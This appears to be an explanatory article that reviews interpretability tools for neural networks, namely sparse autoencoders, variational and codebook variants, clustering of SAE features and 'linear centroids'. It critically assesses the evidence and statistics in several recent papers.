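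An SAE may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher who wants to know why some news headlines attract more clicks can compute thousands of features for each headline, find those that predict clicks, and read their names. A probe for "surprise" might work better than the corresponding feature, but someone would first have to think of looking for surprise. Peng and colleagues also cite work that uses such features to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

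Some of the defects matter less for this use. If a feature suggests that surprise attracts clicks, other people can test the idea without the SAE by rating new headlines for surprise, so it doesn't matter that another seed might have missed the feature. The headlines have to be new because about 500 of 10,000 useless features would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Explaining a network's own computation is harder, because the researcher has to show that the network uses the feature, for instance by changing it, and cannot take a missing feature as evidence that the network lacks the concept.

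## Adding a Gaussian or clustering constraint to the reading tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its own latent representation, a list of feature strengths. Researchers can therefore put a Gaussian penalty on that representation, or replace it with a codebook, without changing the network they are studying. This leaves the network's accuracy intact, but the constraint can make the tool's description of the network less accurate.

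### A Gaussian penalty without noise

Large SAE dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrow ones, such as individual makes of car instead of cars in general. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested whether a variational SAE would learn more general features. Their variational SAE adds a VAE's sampling noise and β-weighted Gaussian penalty to a TopK SAE.

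Noise limits how much information a feature can carry. If a feature's mean *μ* has variance *v* across tokens and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the feature can carry at most about ½ ln(1 + *v*/*σ*²) nats. With *v* = 3 and *σ* = 1 this is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is enough to distinguish "on" from "off" but not for fine detail. Noise would blur the difference between two nearly identical features first, so training might replace them with one broader feature.

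The publicly released code fixes *σ* at 1 and never samples. The KL penalty then reduces to ½‖*μ*‖², so this variational SAE is just a TopK SAE with an ordinary penalty on large activations. Two programs that minimised this loss at first gave very different results. Baker and Li traced the whole difference to five details of the code, such as the initial scale of the decoder's weights. Once they had matched all five, the explained variance differed by only 0.0003, well within chance for 13 training seeds per program. When two reading tools give different results, the cause may therefore be a minor coding choice rather than the idea behind either tool.

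The penalty does not favour general features either. If one feature represents a component with strength 2, its squared strength is 4. If two features with the same direction share the component with strengths of 1 each, their squared strengths total 2, so the penalty slightly favours duplicates.

The penalty spreads activity more evenly over the dictionary. In the ordinary TopK SAE, 75% of features were active less than a tenth as often as they would be under even use. With the penalty, almost none were, but explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.846. Baker and Li measured reconstruction and usage in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the extra active features are easier to name.

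### What noise does to the selection

The results were much worse when the SAE learned *σ* and sampled its features. At the weakest penalty tested, β = 0.0001, explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the penalty raised it only to 0.351, so sampling noise caused about 96% of the drop.

The noise does damage because it is added before the SAE selects features. These SAEs keep the 256 largest of 2,048 feature values for each token. In a trained SAE without noise, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differ by about 0.0001, while the smallest *σ* the code allows is 0.05. The noise therefore changes which features the SAE selects as well as how strong they are.

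To measure this, Baker and Li ran the same tokens through the same trained SAE twice. Their overlap score is the number of features selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one. Two random selections would score 0.067.

| Initial noise *σ* | Overlap between two passes | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.900 |
| 0.050 | 0.292 | 0.749 |
| 0.082 | 0.262 | 0.720 |
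| 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.611 |
| 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.471 |
| 0.368 | 0.086 | 0.351 |
| 0.607 | 0.075 | 0.252 |

An overlap of 0.109 means the two selections share about 50 of their 256 features, compared with 32 for random selections. Even at the lowest noise level, they share only about 116. A person who listed the active features for a word would get a substantially different list each time.

Switching the noise off after training and selecting features by their means would make the list of features repeatable. But in one SAE Baker and Li examined, 71% of the features in a noisy selection were outside the top 256 by mean, and 24% had a mean of zero, so only noise had activated them. The decoder had therefore learned mostly from selections that the means alone would not produce.

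A JumpReLU SAE, which selects features by threshold, was more stable. At low noise its overlap was about 0.71, but its explained variance fell from 0.921 to 0.785. At higher noise levels, the number of active features moved away from the target of 256, falling as low as 122. Baker and Li suggest selecting features probabilistically, or using a prior that gives each feature some probability of being exactly zero.

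These experiments cover one small language model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity target. Separately, Baker and Li compared one fixed-variance variational SAE with one ordinary SAE on a second small model. They reduced the ordinary SAE's dictionary to the 1,474 features that the variational SAE used. The variational SAE did better on spurious correlation removal (0.102 against 0.020) but worse on targeted probe perturbation (0.106 against 0.191). The two benchmarks therefore disagree about which SAE is better, and Chanin's tests give reason to distrust both benchmarks.

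A different combination of VAEs and SAEs may work better. Baker and Li mention VAEase, a hybrid from *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) that reportedly learns sparser representations than either kind of model at equal capacity. Its success would not contradict Baker and Li's results, which concern noise added before a discrete selection. A sparser representation leaves fewer active features to interpret for each input, but it doesn't make those features easier to name.

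### One code for each word

A codebook replaces the list of feature strengths with a single code. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, fitted a codebook between two layers of a frozen language model. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, takes a word's activation from a lower layer, adjusts it slightly, and replaces it with a nearby code. A decoder then predicts the activations at a higher layer. During training, the method samples from the five nearest codes so that more of the codebook is used.

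The decoder also receives the unquantised activations. Garg and colleagues intend this to spare the codes from encoding low-level detail, but it also means the codes need not contain everything the higher layer represents.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on four language models with film reviews, online comments labelled for toxicity, and news articles. One measure was label purity, the share of a code's words that come from texts with the code's most common label. For the RoBERTa model, average purity was 69% on film reviews, which have two labels, and 35% on news articles, which have four. They compare these figures with 50% and 25%. A word's code can also change with its context. In a negative review, "entertainment" received a code that had 91% of its words from negative reviews. In a positive review, it received a different code, with words mostly from positive reviews.

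These baselines are too low for rare codes. If two labels are equally common, a code with only two randomly assigned words has an average purity of 75%, because half the time both words have the same label. RoBERTa had also been fine-tuned to predict these labels, so its activations for ordinary words were likely to reflect them. High purity shows that a code is associated with a label, but people could still find the code's words hard to describe.

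Garg and colleagues also tested whether the codes mattered to a classifier. They found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, looked up its code, and removed that code's direction from the representation of the whole sentence. They then measured how accurately a classifier trained on the original representations predicted the label. Removing CLVQ-VAE's directions reduced accuracy the most in 5 of 12 combinations of model and data set. Directions from ordinary clustering did so in 3, and those from a codebook fitted to a single layer did so in 2.

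The largest drop, 93%, left the classifier 5.9% accurate on film reviews. Because there are only two possible labels, reversing every answer would make it 94% accurate. Removing the direction therefore reversed most of the classifier's decisions without deleting the information about sentiment. The single-layer codebook reduced accuracy to 6.3% in the same test, so linking two layers made almost no difference there.

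Four language models also judged how well each method's concepts explained the predictions. CLVQ-VAE won 66.7% of its pairwise comparisons with other methods, although the abstract describes this figure as the share in which it ranked first. Its average rating was 1.89, compared with 1.68 to 1.82 for the others. The ratings for each method had a standard deviation of almost 0.9.

The study with human readers is more informative. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, but not the sentences. Each cloud showed the words assigned to the same code or cluster as the sentence's most important word. Participants guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with ordinary clustering, and were more confident with CLVQ-VAE. The model had misclassified some of the sentences, so knowing the correct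 label would not always have given participants the right answer.

The 14 people gave very similar answers, so the result depends mainly on the 19 sentences, and the gap of 24 percentage points amounts to fewer than five of them. Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better with a single-layer codebook or an SAE. They also tested only whether a code's words reveal sentiment, which is easier than naming the code correctly.

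### A codebook or ordinary clustering?

A simpler method might find equally useful groups. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) introduced VQLC in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. It fits a codebook to the last layer alone and reconstructs that layer. They compared it with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups.

VQLC's clearest benefit over hierarchical clustering is that it can handle larger datasets. With 500,000 word activations, VQLC took about 9 minutes and k-means about 7. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations and ran out of memory beyond 200,000. For the largest set, VQLC needed 2.5 GB of memory and k-means needed 17.5 GB. Much of that difference comes from VQLC processing the data in small batches, which some versions of k-means also do.

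The evidence that VQLC finds better groups is mixed. Yu and colleagues removed a concept's direction from the representation behind each prediction and measured the change in the model's confidence. Removing VQLC's concepts caused the largest change in six of the nine settings in their main comparison. For RoBERTa, k-means did slightly better on two of the three data sets. For LLaMA on toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with VQLC, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means.

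Three language models acting as judges ranked VQLC's concepts best on average in 8 of 12 settings. In one exception, LLaMA on news, k-means ranked better, with an average of 1.19 against 2.08 for VQLC, though the judges agreed much less there than elsewhere. The judges assessed how well a concept matched the model's prediction, so a high rank is not direct evidence that people would name the concept correctly.

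Some of the groups look easy to name, although the examples here are selected. One group contains baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, and another contains football clubs such as Arsenal and Chelsea.

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with a pretrained SAE. Removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's confidence by 0.444 on news, compared with 0.338 for the SAE. The setup favours VQLC, because its codebook was fitted to the news data and the SAE had to represent each word by its strongest feature alone.

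### Eight codes for a video model

A codebook might be especially useful for a JEPA such as V-JEPA 2, which learns from video and has no decoder. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted eight codes to V-JEPA 2's frozen activations to test whether the codes reflected physical properties. The data were 48 clips of five activities, with each clip represented by 1,568 vectors for small patches.

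Liu used pairs of activities to stand in for differences in physical properties. Archery and bowling represented different grasps, kite flying and high jumping different object shapes, and marching and archery different patterns of movement. As Liu acknowledges, these pairs also differ in scenery, clothing and much else. The codes for archery and bowling could therefore differ because of the setting rather than the grasp.

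The same code was the most common one for all five activities. According to Liu, every archery clip and about 90% of the bowling clips received this code, and the other 10% of the bowling clips received a different one. The reported probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 0.0001. But each activity had only about ten clips, so the difference comes from a single clip. That clip had to belong to one activity or the other, so the difference is no evidence that the codes distinguish archery from bowling.

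The small probability appears to result from counting related observations separately. Liu describes assigning one code to each clip, but also says that the tests treated a clip's patches as independent, although they all come from the same scene. Comparing kite flying with high jumping gave exactly the same figures as comparing archery with bowling. This would be very unlikely with thousands of independent patches, but is easy to explain if one clip made the difference in each pair.

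Marching had the largest effect. About three of ten marching clips received codes other than the common one, compared with none for archery. When we count by clip, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The tests therefore do not show that the codes reliably distinguish these activities, let alone that they represent grasp, shape or movement.

Liu also argues that any structure in the codes must come from V-JEPA 2, because its weights were frozen. Freezing prevents the network from adapting to the codebook, but the codebook can still divide a continuous cloud of vectors into arbitrary groups, as k-means can. Liu accepts this limitation and proposes analysing the continuous vectors directly.

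### Clustering the features of an SAE

Clustering can also group an SAE's features, which may help when several features together describe one variable. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities to a passage being in the first, second or third person. The three probabilities add up to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and points nearer the middle represent greater uncertainty. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) calls a representation with this form a belief geometry and searches for examples in Gemma-2-9B.

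Levinson first divided the directions of 16,384 SAE features into 512 or 768 clusters, each lying close to its own low-dimensional subspace rather than a centroid. He then fitted shapes with several corners to the activations from each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to form a triangle or tetrahedron.

A triangle could appear even if each feature responded to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the fitted shape predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the three clusters built from random features passed.

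This is weaker support than it seems. If five of the 16 clusters had passed at random, there would be a 29% chance that none of the three random clusters was among them. Position in the triangle also combines information from several features, so it could beat any single feature without representing a belief. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary linear model that uses all the features in the cluster.

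Levinson also pushed activations towards a corner and had a language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. This intervention was run only on clusters with at least two corners whose descriptions a language model could recognise in new text. Only one of the five clusters that had passed the prediction test qualified, and its intervention result agreed with its prediction result. The other four were not tested by intervention, so their belief interpretation has not been refuted.

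The qualifying cluster seems to track grammatical person. Its steering score was 0.42, while the random clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36. But the judge could not reliably recognise the corner labelled "second person", even though 78% of the examples near corners were near that one. In the interior, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most, position in the triangle also predicted worse than a single feature. Another cluster predicted well both near the corners and in the interior, but its corners had no consistent description.

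### A different meaning of "centroid"

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "centroid" for a vector computed separately for each input, which is unrelated to the average of a cluster. Each entry is the sum of the rates at which a layer's outputs change with one input coordinate. For a layer with outputs 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, the centroid is (1, 4). The centroid summarises what the layer does to nearby inputs, whereas an activation describes the input's position.

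They hypothesise that the features a network uses correspond to directions among these vectors. In one test, they coloured pictures of clothing and varied how closely the colour was linked to the kind of garment. A probe could decode colour from ordinary activations even when colour was irrelevant to the network's task. When the probe was applied to centroids, its accuracy depended on how useful colour was to the task. They also trained SAEs on activations and on centroids from an image network, and the centroid features better predicted the class of new images.

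These vectors may therefore help separate information that a network uses from information that is present but unused. But adding up the responses can hide a property that the network uses. If one output is *x*₁ and another is −*x*₁, their responses cancel and the centroid is zero, although both outputs depend entirely on *x*₁. The results also provide little evidence about centroid-based regularisers, because the method doesn't pull activations towards shared points.

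### What each constraint gains and loses

Unlike an SAE that samples, a trained codebook that picks the nearest code always gives the same output for the same activation. Repeating the training may still produce different codes. In Garg and colleagues' removal test, the standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds was 0.004 for RoBERTa on news and 0.061 for LLaMA on film reviews. Even similar scores wouldn't require similar codes, because two codebooks can divide a continuous cloud of activations in different places and represent it equally well.

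The main drawback of a codebook is limited coverage. With 400 codes, a single choice can convey at most 8.6 bits about a word. If a text can have one of 20 topics and one of three tones, a codebook needs 60 codes to represent every combination, while an SAE can use 23 features and activate two at a time. Making the codebook larger does not necessarily help. When Garg and colleagues increased its size from 400 to 1,200 codes, usage rose only from the equivalent of 139 equally common codes to 185. In contrast, the Gaussian penalty without noise brought more of an SAE's dictionary into use, though it made reconstruction modestly worse.

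There is stronger evidence that codes are easy to name, since each comes with a list of words, and people in a test could use those words to guess a model's predictions. The Gaussian experiments include no comparable test. But a code for "entertainment" in negative reviews combines a word with a sentiment. Someone who wants to follow sentiment across all words has to find every code that includes it, and a clear name for one code doesn't identify the others.
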